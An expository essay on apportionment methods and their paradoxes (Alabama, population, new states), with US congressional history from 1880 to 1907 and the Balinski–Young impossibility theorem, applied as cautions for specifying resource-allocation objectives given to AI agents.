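# Apportionment paradoxes as warnings for specifying allocation objectives for AI agents

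## Dividing whole units in proportion: the methods and the conditions they are judged by

Apportionment is the division of a fixed number of whole units among claimants in proportion to their claims. The best-known case is a legislature, where states receive seats by population or parties receive them by votes. The same arithmetic applies wherever the units cannot be split. Peters's *COMSOC Lecture 4* (2025) mentions allocating train drivers to metro lines and teachers to schools, and rounding percentages so that they add up to 100. Balinski and Young's *The Theory of Apportionment* (1980), a working paper that sets out much of the modern theory, adds courts and hospitals.

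Each claimant i has a claim pᵢ, the number that sets its proportion: a population, a vote count, a headcount. P stands for the sum of all the claims and h for the total, meaning the number of units on offer. (Most authors have parliaments in mind and call h the house size.) The exact share of claimant i is then

qᵢ = h · pᵢ / P

and it is almost never a whole number. Many authors call it the quota, or standard quota.

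Rounding each exact share to the nearest whole number is the natural approach, but it can allocate too few units or too many. Peters gives the smallest example, in which three equal claimants divide one unit. Each exact share is one third, which rounds to zero, so nobody receives the unit. For the opposite case, suppose claimants A, B and C have claims of 264, 361 and 375, and there are ten units to divide. The exact shares are 2.64, 3.61 and 3.75, which round to 3, 4 and 4, a total of eleven. A further rule has to decide who goes without, and an apportionment method is such a rule.

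### Hamilton's method

Hamilton's method, which many countries call the method of largest remainders, first rounds every exact share down. In the example, A gets 2, B gets 3 and C gets 3, which leaves two units. These go to the claimants with the largest remainders. C has 0.75, A has 0.64 and B has 0.61, so C and A get one more each, and the result is 3, 3 and 4. B's claim is 97 larger than A's, but both end up with three units because B's remainder is 0.03 smaller than A's.

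A good argument for Hamilton's method is that, among all the ways of dividing h units, it minimises the sum of the distances |aᵢ − qᵢ|, where aᵢ is the number of units claimant i receives and qᵢ is its exact share. It also minimises the sum of the squared distances. A designer who asks for the division closest to the exact shares is therefore asking for Hamilton's method, perhaps without knowing it.

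### Divisor methods

A divisor method instead uses a common divisor x, the amount of claim per unit. *Inverse optimization for divisor methods of apportionment* (Kawane, Nagano and Izunaga, 2026) describes the procedure as a loop that starts with a trial value of x, divides every claim by it and rounds the quotients. If the results add up to more than h, the procedure raises x, and if they add up to less, it lowers x. It repeats these steps until the total is h.

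What distinguishes one divisor method from another is where it rounds. Between any whole number k and the next one, k + 1, the method has a threshold d(k). A quotient below the threshold goes down to k and a quotient above it goes up to k + 1. (A quotient exactly on the threshold may go either way, which is how ties arise.) Five choices of threshold have a long history:

| Method | Threshold d(k) | First four thresholds | Rounding |
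|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | k | 0, 1, 2, 3 | always up |
| Dean | k(k + 1) / (k + ½) | 0, 1.333, 2.400, 3.429 | at the harmonic mean of k and k + 1 |
| Hill | √(k(k + 1)) | 0, 1.414, 2.449, 3.464 | at the geometric mean |
| Webster | k + ½ | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | to the nearest whole number |
| Jefferson | k + 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | always down |

Europeans call Jefferson's method D'Hondt and Webster's method Sainte-Laguë. The US House of Representatives uses Hill's method, and Japan's House of Representatives has adopted Adams's method.

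For the claims 264, 361 and 375, an obvious first divisor is 100, since there are 1,000 people for ten units. With that divisor, Jefferson's method gives 2, 3 and 3, which is two units short. A divisor of 90 gives quotients of 2.93, 4.01 and 4.17, which round down to 2, 4 and 4, for a total of ten. Webster's method allocates eleven units with a divisor of 100, which is one too many. With a divisor of 104, the quotients are 2.54, 3.47 and 3.61, which round to 3, 3 and 4. Hamilton's, Adams's, Dean's and Hill's methods give the same allocation.

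The search for a divisor has an equivalent that involves no trial and error. Claimant i holds at least k + 1 units exactly when its quotient pᵢ/x has reached d(k), which is to say when x is no larger than pᵢ/d(k). So one can write down the numbers pᵢ/d(0), pᵢ/d(1), pᵢ/d(2) and so on for every claimant, and pick the h largest from the whole table. Each number picked is one unit for the claimant in whose row it stands. For Jefferson's method this means dividing each claim by 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the ten largest numbers in bold:

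| Claimant | ÷ 1 | ÷ 2 | ÷ 3 | ÷ 4 | ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (264) | **264** | **132** | 88 | 66 | 52.8 |
| B (361) | **361** | **180.5** | **120.3** | **90.25** | 72.2 |
| C (375) | **375** | **187.5** | **125** | **93.75** | 75 |

A has two bold numbers and B and C have four each, as before. The smallest number picked is 90.25 and the largest not picked is 88. Any divisor between them gives this same division, which is why picking the largest numbers is equivalent to using a divisor. In the tables for Adams, Dean and Hill, the first threshold is zero, so the first entry in every row counts as infinite, and every claimant gets one unit before any gets a second, provided there are enough units.

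The choice of threshold usually affects only a unit or two, but it determines which claimants get them. Marshall, Olkin and Pukelsheim (2002), in *A majorization comparison of apportionment methods in proportional representation*, reproduce an example of Balinski and Young's with 36 units and six claims: 27,744, 25,178, 19,951, 14,610, 9,225 and 3,292. Rounding the exact shares in the ordinary way allocates 35 units, and each of the five methods gives the 36th to a different claimant. Adams's method gives it to the smallest claim, Dean's to 9,225, Hill's to 14,610, Webster's to 19,951 and Jefferson's to the largest.

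The methods fall in this order because a low threshold rounds more quotients up, and rounding up matters most to claimants with small quotients. Marshall and colleagues prove the general result that moving along the list from Adams to Jefferson never reduces the combined units of the largest claimants, however many of them one counts.

### Conditions on a method

Balinski and Young hold that the properties of a method matter much more than its formula, and they warn against choosing a method because its formula looks reasonable. Each divisor method is best by its own measure of inequality, Hamilton's method is best by distance from the exact shares, and the choice of measure is largely ad hoc. Their view seems right. Properties are also more useful to ask people about, because even those with no opinion about geometric means have opinions about losing a unit for no reason.

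In this section, fᵢ(p, h) is the number of units that method f gives claimant i when the list of claims is p and the total is h. The definitions below come from *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022).

The **quota rule** requires that every claimant gets its exact share rounded either down or up:

⌊qᵢ⌋ ≤ fᵢ(p, h) ≤ ⌈qᵢ⌉ for every i,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up. Hamilton's method satisfies it by construction. Divisor methods need not, since they never look at exact shares at all. In the example with 36 units the largest claimant has an exact share of 9.99, and Jefferson's method gives it 11. According to Peters, Jefferson's is the only divisor method that never leaves a claimant below its exact share rounded down, and Adams's is the only one that never takes a claimant above its exact share rounded up. No divisor method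 can guarantee both.

**House monotonicity** requires that no claimant loses a unit when only the total grows:

fᵢ(p, h) ≤ fᵢ(p, h + 1) for every i.

A violation of house monotonicity is called the Alabama paradox. Every divisor method is house monotone. Suppose the divisor x hands out exactly h units. With h + 1 units, x leaves one over, so the divisor has to come down. A smaller divisor makes every quotient larger, and a larger quotient never rounds to a smaller number, so nobody loses a unit. The table shows this too, since its entries do not depend on h and a larger total only means picking one more of them. This is also why, as *Sequential Apportionment from Stationary Divisor Methods* (2025) points out, one can hand out the units all together or one at a time and get the same division. Hamilton's method has no such guarantee, because a change in h changes every remainder and can reorder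 them.

**Population monotonicity** is about changes in the claims. It requires that a claimant whose claim has not shrunk never loses a unit while one whose claim has not grown gains one. In symbols, there must be no two claimants i and j, no lists of claims p and p′ and no totals h and h′ such that

pᵢ′ ≥ pᵢ and pⱼ′ ≤ pⱼ, but fᵢ(p′, h′) < fᵢ(p, h) and fⱼ(p′, h′) > fⱼ(p, h).

Population monotonicity implies house monotonicity because it applies even when the totals h and h′ differ. If one unit is added while all claims stay the same, and some claimant loses a unit, then another must gain one, since the total has risen. Neither claim has changed, so this violates population monotonicity.

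Divisor methods satisfy it as well. Let x be the old divisor and x′ the new one, and suppose that i loses a unit while j gains one, although i's claim has not shrunk and j's has not grown. Then i's quotient has fallen, which requires x′ to be larger than x, and j's quotient has risen, which requires x′ to be smaller than x. This is a contradiction, so no such transfer can occur.

Other authors use the same name for different conditions, and the differences matter when writing one into a specification. The version a mathematician would probably try first requires that i not lose a unit if pᵢ rises while all other claims stay the same. Balinski and Young set this aside on the ground that real claims all change at once, so the case rarely arises. Another version requires that a claimant whose exact share rises never lose a unit, but they prove that no method can guarantee this with three or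 more claimants, except at a couple of special totals. They settled on a version that compares growth rates, which Balinski and Young (1979) state for a fixed total in *The Webster Method of Apportionment*. If i's claim has grown by a larger factor than j's, i must not lose units while j gains them. Unlike the definition above, this covers pairs in which both claims grow. *US vs. European Apportionment Practices* (Kóczy, Biró and Sziklai, 2017) uses a weaker version of this condition, in which only two claims grow and the rest stay the same.

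Hamilton's method satisfies the quota rule but fails both kinds of monotonicity. The divisor methods satisfy both kinds of monotonicity but fail the quota rule. *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible* (2026) proves that no method can combine the quota rule with population monotonicity, even for four claimants.

### Allocation objectives for an AI agent

An allocation objective specifies what an AI agent should count as a good division. It may be a quantity to minimise, such as the summed distance from the exact shares, or a constraint, such as the quota rule, but often it will just be a sentence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, includes only those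 that can pursue a high-level objective without step-by-step instructions.

High-level objectives tend to leave out how to round. Suppose a designer tells an agent to divide ten machines among three teams in proportion to headcount, and the headcounts are 264, 361 and 375. The agent follows the instruction whether it returns 3, 3 and 4 or 2, 4 and 4. The instruction doesn't specify a method or require the agent to use the same one each time.

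Agents already do some of this work. NVIDIA's documentation for its Run:ai agent shows an engineer asking in plain words for a new project with a quota of four GPUs, the processors that run AI workloads, and the agent sets it up. A person chooses the number in that example, but in the simulation behind *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) a language model decides the allocation. In each round it assigns a task to one of several smaller models and gets feedback scores for efficiency (return on investment) and fairness (the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality). Rules produced by AI systems can also stay in use for a long time. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a scheduling heuristic discovered by its agent AlphaEvolve had been running in Google's data centres for over a year.

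The monotonicity conditions become a practical concern when a division is repeated often. The US House divides its seats once a decade. An agent that re-divides machines every night does so about 3,650 times in the same period, while headcounts drift and the total changes whenever a machine fails or a new one arrives. Each change could cause a monotonicity failure, such as a team losing a machine because the cluster grew. Anyone can check the quota rule on a single division by comparing it with the exact shares, but finding a monotonicity failure requires comparing two divisions, each of which may look sensible.

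This limits what human approval can catch, because a person who approves tonight's division without seeing last night's cannot notice the paradox, however careful they are. Some actions also run without individual approval. Anthropic found that 73% of the tool calls on its public API appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped watching. Nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, so these figures are weak evidence about agents that allocate things.

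*AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a framework for testing agents, uses the software testing term "metamorphic relation" for a property that must hold across related inputs. It notes that testers turned to such relations for programs whose correct output nobody can state in advance. Agents are often such programs. A tester can check house monotonicity, which is one such relation, without deciding what the right division is, by running the agent with h units and again with h + 1, then looking for a claimant who receives fewer.

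## Alabama, 1880: a larger total that costs a claimant a unit

After the 1880 census, the US Congress had to decide how many seats the House of Representatives should have before dividing them among the states. C. W. Seaton, chief clerk of the Census Office, calculated how many seats Hamilton's method would give each state at every total from 275 to 350. As Gölz and colleagues recount, he discovered that Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300, even though the populations were the same.

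Futility Closet's *Apportionment Paradoxes* (2013) gives Alabama's remainder at 299 seats as 0.646, slightly higher than those of Texas and Illinois. Its exact share was 7.646 seats, and the remainder was just large enough to earn it an eighth. At 300 seats, every state's exact share grew by a factor of 300/299, which raised Alabama's to 7.672. Texas and Illinois were larger states, so their remainders grew more and both overtook Alabama's. Each gained a seat, but the total had grown by only one, so Alabama lost its eighth.

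A text from the University of Wisconsin–Madison puts the first such case a decade earlier. On the 1870 figures, Rhode Island would have had two seats in a House of 270 but only one in a House of 280. Neither Rhode Island nor Alabama lost a seat to the paradox at the time. In the 1880s Congress chose 325 seats, a total at which Hamilton's and Webster's methods agree.

### Why the smaller claimant loses

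Peters has an example small enough to check by hand. Three claimants have claims of 145, 340 and 515, and Hamilton's method divides first ten units among them and then eleven:

| Claim | Exact share of 10 | Units | Exact share of 11 | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 1.45 | 2 | 1.595 | 1 |
| 340 | 3.40 | 3 | 3.740 | 4 |
| 515 | 5.15 | 5 | 5.665 | 6 |

With ten units, rounding each claimant's share down allocates nine, and the smallest claimant gets the last one because its remainder, 0.45, is the largest. With eleven units, rounding down still allocates nine, leaving two. The smallest claimant gets neither, because its remainder of 0.595 now ranks third, behind 0.740 and 0.665.

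All three exact shares grew by 10%, but Hamilton's method compares remainders in units, and 10% of a large share is more units than 10% of a small one. Each new unit adds pᵢ/P, claimant i's fraction of all claims, to that claimant's exact share. The eleventh unit therefore adds 0.145 to the smallest claimant's exact share, 0.340 to the middle one's and 0.515 to the largest one's.

A claimant can lose a unit when the total rises only if another claimant overtakes it in the queue for leftover units, and only a claimant with a larger claim can do that. The largest claimant therefore can never lose a unit this way.

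### Colorado and Maine, 1901

Twenty years later the paradox threatened real seats. The Director of the Census had given Congress Hamilton tables for totals from 350 to 400, and Albert Hopkins of Illinois, who chaired the House's census committee, introduced a bill for 357 seats that gave Colorado two and Maine three. In the debate of 4 January (Congressional Record, 1901), John Shafroth of Colorado pointed out that his state got three seats at every other total in the tables. When the total rose from 356 to 357, Colorado's exact share rose from about 2.57 to about 2.58, yet the state lost its third seat.

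According to Shafroth, Maine had four seats at totals of 383, 384 and 385, three at 386, four again at 387 and 388, and three at 389 and 390. "Now you see it and now you don't," he said. He had taken the Colorado figures to the Census Bureau, where the man in charge of the tables told him there must be a mistake, then recalculated the whole column and found none. When Shafroth asked Hopkins to explain the figures to the House, another member called out that this was the "Alabama paradox", and Hopkins replied that explaining it took no mathematical genius.

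The debate is weak evidence for the usual story that Hopkins, the chairman, used the total to take a seat from Colorado. Bogomolny (2002) gives a version of that story in *The Constitution and Paradoxes*, writing that Hopkins seized the opportunity that the tables offered. But the House already had 357 members, and Hopkins defended that number at length for other reasons. He argued that members in the back rows could not take part, that many committees never met, and that the larger House his opponents wanted would cost $500,000 to $750,000 more a year. He may have had other motives as well, but Colorado would have lost its seat at 357 whatever they were.

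The clearer case of steering was on the other side, where Edwin Burleigh of Maine proposed a House of 386 instead. Eight states, including Maine, stood to lose a seat under Hopkins's bill, and Burleigh's would let all eight keep it. His allies openly chose the total by its result. "Give us a ratio that will save all the States," said Charles Curtis of Kansas, which was also one of the eight.

Hopkins objected that the figures were rigged, correctly pointing out that Hamilton's method gives Maine only three seats in a House of 386. Burleigh's supporters had taken the table for 384 seats, where Maine had four, and added one seat each for Nebraska and Virginia. These were the only states in that table with a fraction above one half and no extra seat, though Hopkins said the seats had been added without rhyme or reason. Dividing the total population of 74,565,906 by 384 gives 194,182. Dividing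 each state's population by that number and rounding to the nearest whole number, with at least one seat for every state, gives a total of 386 seats, so Burleigh's bill was in effect Webster's method. Chester Long of Kansas told the House that the bill's supporters were following Webster, and Hopkins answered that the two methods hardly differed.

Hopkins's best argument came from an 1881 letter by Francis Walker, then superintendent of the census, attacking the practice of giving an extra seat to every state with a fraction above one half. Walker imagined 23 counties with a total of 120,000 inhabitants and 200 seats, or 600 people per seat. Rounding down fills 190 seats and the counties with the ten largest fractions get the rest, but county G still has a fraction above one half. If G gets a seat too, there are 201 seats and 597 people per seat, which pushes county U's fraction above one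 half. Giving U a seat makes 202 and pushes county Q's fraction above one half, and the same then happens with I and O in turn. Walker concluded that one has to stop at the original number or give up on having any principle.

The chain continues only because Walker recalculates the ratio after every seat. If the ratio stays at 600, G gets its seat and the process ends at 201. Robert Davis of Florida saw this during the debate. Florida, Colorado and North Dakota all had fractions above one half but got no extra seat under the committee's bill, and he asked whether the House could leave the divisor alone and add three members. Hopkins said he had already explained the matter. Davis's proposal was again Webster's method, this time with 360 seats.

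On 16 January 1901, Congress set the size of the House at 386 seats, with three for Colorado and four for Maine (U.S. Congress, 1901). Young, Balinski's co-author, writes that the Alabama paradox led Congress to abandon Hamilton's method for Webster's. That is probably part of the reason, but the members from the eight states also had a seat to save, whatever they thought of the method.

Under Hamilton's method, whoever sets the total can choose one that takes a seat from a single claimant, even if that claimant would keep the seat at the totals on either side. Colorado lost a seat this way at a total of 357. House monotonicity rules this out, because changing the total can then take a unit from a claimant only if the total shrinks. Shafroth in effect checked this when he searched the Director's other tables, which fixed the number of people per seat and rounded to the nearest whole number,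 and found no case like Colorado's. The total still decides who gets the last unit, so a team that has a say in how many machines go into a shared pool has a reason to care about the number.

### The division closest to the exact shares

Hamilton's method minimises the distance from the exact shares, so a harmless-sounding instruction is enough to produce the paradox. Suppose a designer tells an agent to "match the proportions as closely as possible." With ten machines and teams of 145, 340 and 515 people, an agent that measures closeness by distance from the exact shares allocates 2, 3 and 5. When an eleventh machine arrives, the agent takes one machine from the smallest team and gives each of the other two teams one more.

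To see why Hamilton's method achieves the smallest distance, take the sum of the squared gaps between the units aᵢ and the exact shares qᵢ:

Σ (aᵢ − qᵢ)².

Now hand out the h units one at a time, starting from nothing. One more unit for a claimant that holds a units and has an exact share of q changes the sum by

(a + 1 − q)² − (a − q)² = 1 − 2(q − a).

The best recipient for each unit is therefore the claimant with the largest shortfall, q − a. Claimants short by a whole unit or more come first, until everyone has at least their exact share rounded down. The shortfalls left are the remainders, and the remaining units go to the largest of these, as in Hamilton's method. Handing out units one by one minimizes the sum because each further unit for the same claimant improves it by less than the one before.

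Minimising the sum of the absolute gaps allocates units in the same order. Each unit reduces the sum by 1 while the recipient is short by at least one unit, and by 2r − 1 when the recipient is short by only a remainder r, so larger remainders still come first. Peters states the same result for higher powers of the gaps, so a designer can't avoid the paradox by penalising large gaps more heavily.

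In the example with eleven machines, the squared gaps add up to 0.534 for a division of 1, 4 and 6. The best division that lets the smallest team keep both its machines is 2, 4 and 5, for which they add up to 0.674. An agent that let the team keep both would do worse on the measure it was supposed to minimise.

This procedure hands out units one at a time, but it requires the total, h, in advance because every exact share depends on it. If h changes, the procedure has to start over.

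### An objective in which the total cancels

The repair is to measure the gaps per person. (The claims here are headcounts, but any other claim works the same way.) A claimant's members have aᵢ/pᵢ units each, and the average over everyone is h/P. If each person counts once, the total squared error is

Σ pᵢ (aᵢ/pᵢ − h/P)².

"Match the proportions as closely as possible" describes this objective just as well as the other one. Multiplying it out gives

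Σ aᵢ²/pᵢ − 2(h/P) Σ aᵢ + (h²/P²) Σ pᵢ.

The units add up to h and the claims add up to P, so this simplifies to

Σ aᵢ²/pᵢ − h²/P.

The last term is the same for every way of dividing h units, so it doesn't affect which division is best. Minimising Σ aᵢ²/pᵢ is enough, and that sum contains neither h nor any exact share.

One more unit for a claimant that holds a units and has a claim of p adds

((a + 1)² − a²) / p = 2(a + ½) / p

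to the sum. The cheapest place for the next unit is therefore wherever p/(a + ½) is largest. These are the numbers in the table for Webster's method, whose thresholds are ½, 1½, 2½ and so on. Each successive unit for the same claimant costs more than the last, so picking the h cheapest units gives the best division of h units. To get the best division of h + 1 units, one picks the next cheapest and leaves the earlier ones where they are.

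With claims of 145, 340 and 515, the first ten units are split 1, 4 and 5. The eleventh goes to the claimant with the highest of 145/1.5, 340/4.5 and 515/5.5, which are 96.7, 75.6 and 93.6. That is the smallest claimant, so the split becomes 2, 4 and 5. The twelfth unit goes to the largest claimant.

The two objectives are more alike than they look. Since aᵢ − qᵢ equals pᵢ(aᵢ/pᵢ − h/P), the sum that Hamilton's method minimises consists of the same per-person gaps, squared, but with a weight of pᵢ² where the other has pᵢ. Multiplying that version out gives

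Σ aᵢ² − 2(h/P) Σ pᵢaᵢ + (h²/P²) Σ pᵢ².

The middle term no longer cancels. The sum Σ pᵢaᵢ is larger when the larger claimants hold more of the units, and the factor in front of it grows with h. Each increase in the total therefore favours large claimants slightly more, and occasionally this is enough to take a unit from a claimant that already had it. With a weight of pᵢ, the corresponding sum is Σ aᵢ, which equals h however the units are divided.

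Webster's method avoids the paradox, but with ten units its allocation of 1, 4 and 5 is further from the exact shares than Hamilton's 2, 3 and 5. The squared gaps sum to 0.585 for Webster and 0.485 for Hamilton. The smallest team could reasonably complain that it gets one machine for an exact share of 1.45, while the middle team's 3.40 is rounded up to four. The middle team would reply that under Hamilton's allocation its people would have the fewest machines per head. With other claims, Webster's method can also break the quota rule.

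### Targets that move with the budget

An objective that measures distance from a set of targets is risky when the targets depend on the budget. The best division of a larger budget may then give some claimants fewer units, and an agent that re-optimises from scratch will take those units back. The remedy in Webster's case was an objective that adds up one term per claimant. Each term depends only on that claimant's claim and units, and each further unit adds more to the term than the last. As long as the claims stay fixed, an agent that minimises this sum never has to take back a unit because the total grew, though it may have to take units back if the claims change.

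Checking whether the budget appears in the formula is an unreliable test, though. The per-person objective contains h as first written, but h cancels, so it is harmless. One has to do the algebra or run the method at neighbouring totals, as Seaton did.

A method can avoid the paradox even if its targets change with the total. Peters describes one that Balinski and Young discovered in 1975, which picks numbers from Jefferson's table but skips any that would take a claimant above its exact share rounded up. That ceiling depends on the total, but it never falls as units are added, so a unit that was within the ceiling when the claimant received it stays within it. The method satisfies both the quota rule and house monotonicity, so a designer who insists on the quota rule doesn't have to accept the Alabama paradox. On the three claims above, it gives 1, 3 and 6 with ten units and 1, 4 and 6 with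 eleven. It does keep some of Jefferson's tilt towards large claims, since with ten units the largest claimant gets six on an exact share of 5.15.

An objective that doesn't refer to the budget can also make a claimant lose a unit when the budget grows. Suppose a small job runs on one machine and is worth 3, while a large job needs two machines and is worth 5. An agent that maximises total value runs the small job when it has one machine and the large job when it has two, so the small job loses its machine. The argument for Webster's method fails here because the large job's first machine is worth nothing without the second. The agent therefore can't build the best plan for two machines by adding to the best plan for one. Most designers would probably want the agent to take the machine away in this case.

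## Virginia, Maine and Oklahoma, 1901–1907: changing claims and the impossibility theorem

Fixing the total prevents the Alabama paradox, but Hamilton's method can still go wrong when the claims change. The standard example, which Gölz and colleagues retell, comes from the years around 1900. Virginia had 1,854,184 people and Maine had 694,466. Over the following year, Virginia grew by 19,767 people (1.07%) and Maine by 4,649 (0.67%). Virginia grew more in both absolute and percentage terms, yet Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine.

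With 386 seats and a national population of 74,562,608, Virginia's exact share was 9.599 and Maine's was 3.595, so Virginia's remainder was ahead by less than 0.004. A year later both states were larger, but the country had grown faster than either, so both exact shares were smaller. If the national population grew by a factor of g, the new exact shares were 9.701/g for Virginia and 3.619/g for Maine. Maine's remainder is the larger one when

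3.619/g − 3 > 9.701/g − 9,

which is true once g exceeds 1.0137. National growth of 1.4% was therefore enough. The mechanism is the one that cost Alabama its seat, running in reverse: the exact shares shrink instead of growing, so this time the larger state loses out.

Virginia's loss of the seat was only a calculation, although Peters's slides present it as real. Congress had divided the seats in January 1901 and did not do so again until after the 1910 census.

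Both states were growing in that example. Young (2004), in *Fairness in Apportionment*, found a starker case by applying Hamilton's method to the state populations of 1960 and 1961. North Dakota, the only state losing people, would have gained a seat at the expense of Pennsylvania, which was growing. Pennsylvania's exact share fell from 27.576 to 27.350 seats because it was growing more slowly than the country. North Dakota's fell only from 1.541 to 1.519, which left it with the larger remainder.

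### Absolute and relative population monotonicity

The difference between these two examples matters for anyone who wants to write the condition down. In its absolute form, which is the one defined at the start, population monotonicity depends only on whether each claim has grown or shrunk. North Dakota's gain breaks this. Maine's does not, because Maine's population had grown. The relative form compares growth rates, so that claimant i must not lose a unit to claimant j when

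pᵢ′/pᵢ ≥ pⱼ′/pⱼ,

and Maine's gain breaks that. Any transfer that breaks the absolute form also breaks the relative one, so the relative form is the more demanding of the two.

For a method that looks only at proportions, however, the two forms are equivalent. Multiplying every claim by the same factor makes no difference to such a method, so one can rescale the later census until Virginia's population is exactly what it was before. Maine's rescaled population is then slightly smaller than before, and the same transfer violates the absolute form too. A designer choosing between methods of this kind can therefore use either form, but the choice matters when checking a log of actual divisions. If every team in an organisation is hiring, every claim grows, and a test based on the absolute form would pass every division as long as the total being divided stayed the same.

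Divisor methods also satisfy the relative form, by nearly the same argument as before. All claimants share one divisor, so if i's quotient falls while j's rises, i must have grown more slowly than j.

### Oklahoma, 1907

Oklahoma became a state in 1907 with about a million people, enough for five seats, and the House grew from 386 seats to 391 to make room for it. Nothing else had changed, and one would expect the other 45 states to keep what they had. *Brand new state, Brand new state, gonna treat you great*, a popular account of the episode, sets out what Hamilton's method gives:

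| State | Exact share of 386 | Seats | Exact share of 391 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 37.606 | 38 | 37.589 | 37 |
| Maine | 3.595 | 3 | 3.594 | 4 |
| Oklahoma | – | – | 5.175 | 5 |

Oklahoma gets exactly the five seats that Congress added for it, but New York loses a seat to Maine, a result known as the new states paradox. This happens because Oklahoma's exact share is 5.175 seats, 0.175 more than it receives, which leaves the other states with exact shares that add up to 385.825 instead of 386. The reduction is proportional to each state's size, so New York's exact share drops by 0.017 and Maine's by less than 0.002.

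New York's loss was hypothetical, but the same account treats it as real and says the state waited three years for the next census to correct it. Caulfield explains in *Apportioning Representatives in the United States Congress* that Congress had already adopted Webster's method, and clerks were calculating what would have happened under Hamilton's. Dividing each state's population by 194,182, the number of people per seat used in the 1901 apportionment, gives 37.4 for New York and 3.6 for Maine. New York therefore already had 37 seats and Maine four, and Oklahoma's arrival changed neither.

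Here Hamilton's method violates coherence, which Balinski and Young call uniformity. Coherence requires every part of a fair division to be fair too. If you reapply a coherent method to any group of claimants alone, using the total units they received, each claimant gets the same number as before. (If there are ties, the old division must be among the tied results.) With Oklahoma in the Union, the other 45 states hold 386 seats in total. A coherent method would give each of them the same number of seats if it divided those 386 among them alone.

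Oklahoma's admission exposed an inconsistency in Hamilton's method that New York and Maine could have found without a new state joining. In the House of 386, the method gave New York 38 seats and Maine 3. When it divides those 41 seats between the two states alone, their exact shares are 37.42 and 3.58, so New York gets 37 and Maine gets 4.

Divisor methods are coherent because each claimant's result depends only on its own claim and the divisor, so the divisor that produced the whole division also produces any part of it. This would be useful in an organisation where teams check an agent's allocations. Two teams that suspect their split is unfair can redo it using only their own headcounts and machines. Under Hamilton's method, that check can fail even when the agent has made no mistake.

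Unfortunately, Balinski and Young also state that no coherent method can satisfy the quota rule.

### An instruction that no agent can follow without a paradox

Suppose a designer tells an agent to re-divide the machines whenever headcounts change or a team joins, and to keep every team less than one machine away from its exact share. The second requirement is the quota rule. An agent that used Hamilton's method to do this would sometimes take a machine from a team that had grown and give it to one that had shrunk.

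Peters gives an example with ten machines. Hamilton's method allocates 2, 3 and 5 machines to three teams of 145, 340 and 515 people. The smallest team then hires two people, the middle team loses two and the largest team loses fifty. The exact shares are now 1.55, 3.56 and 4.89, and Hamilton's method gives 1, 4 and 5. The only team that grew has lost a machine to a team that shrank. Webster's method moves a machine in the other direction on the same numbers, from 1, 4 and 5 to 2, 3 and 5.

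A cleverer agent could have followed the instruction here without any paradox by leaving the machines where they were, because the old division still has every team less than one machine away from its exact share. But the Balinski–Young theorem shows that no method satisfying the quota rule, whether Hamilton's or another, can avoid such paradoxes in every case. Balinski and Young stated the theorem in 1979 for a fixed total and the relative form of population monotonicity. With four or more claimants, and a total at least three larger than the number of claimants, no method satisfies both this form of monotonicity and the quota rule. They assumed a few background conditions, such as that a method depends only on the numbers and not on the claimants' names.

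A short proof, which Peters gives, needs only one extra assumption: a claimant with a larger claim never gets fewer units than one with a smaller claim. It uses four claimants, ten units and two sets of claims:

| Claimant | Claim before | Exact share | Claim after | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 699 | 6.99 | 680 | 8.02 |
| 2 | 52 | 0.52 | 55 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.50 | 56 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 199 | 1.99 | 57 | 0.67 |

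Before the change, the quota rule allows claimant 1 at most seven units and claimant 4 at most two. That leaves at least one unit for claimants 2 and 3 together. Claimant 2 has a larger claim than claimant 3, so by the assumption claimant 2 must have at least one unit.

After the change, the quota rule gives claimant 1 at least eight units. That leaves at most two for the other three claimants, so at least one of them gets nothing. Claimant 2 now has the smallest claim of the three, so by the same assumption as before, it must get nothing.

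Claimant 1 gained at least one unit even though its claim fell from 699 to 680, while Claimant 2 lost every unit it had even though its claim rose from 52 to 55. With the total fixed at ten, this violates even the absolute form of population monotonicity. The proof does not depend on how the method works, so it applies to every method that meets the quota rule and the assumption.

With these claims, Hamilton's method changes the allocation from 7, 1, 0 and 2 units to 8, 0, 1 and 1. This is the paradox, because a claimant whose claim grew loses a unit to one whose claim shrank. Webster's method starts from the same allocation and changes it to 7, 1, 1 and 1, which avoids the paradox but gives claimant 1 only seven units when its exact share is 8.02. The designer has to decide which of these two problems to accept.

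### Without the assumption about larger claimants

The assumption is harmless for an ordinary method, but Gölz and colleagues wanted to drop it because they were studying lotteries, in which a single draw may favour a smaller state so that every state gets its exact share on average. Dropping it is also of interest for ordinary methods. A designer might let the agent round up the safety team before anyone else, or break close calls by seniority. Such a rule could easily give a smaller team more machines than a larger one, and the short proof does not apply to it.

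Gölz and colleagues proved that this does not help with five claimants. Their proof again uses ten units throughout:

| | Claimant 1 | Claimants 2 and 3, each | Claimant 4 | Claimant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims at the start | 824 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Exact shares at the start | 8.24 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Claims in case 1 | 824 | 44 | 44 | 222 |
| Exact shares in case 1 | 6.99 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.88 |
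| Claims in case 2 | 824 | 1 | 44 | 44 |
| Exact shares in case 2 | 9.02 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

At the start, the quota rule gives claimant 1 either nine units or eight.

If claimant 1 gets nine units, one of the others, here numbered claimant 5, gets the tenth. Claimant 5's claim then grows to 222. Claimant 1 may now have at most seven units and claimant 5 at most two, so at least one unit goes to claimant 2, 3 or 4, none of whom had any before. Claimant 1 has lost units and the claimant who receives this unit has gained one, although neither claim has changed.

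If claimant 1 gets eight units, two of the others, say claimants 4 and 5, get one each. Now suppose the claims of 2 and 3 shrink to 1. Claimant 1 must then have at least nine units, so claimants 4 and 5 cannot both keep theirs. Again a unit moves to claimant 1 from a claimant whose claim, like claimant 1's, has not changed.

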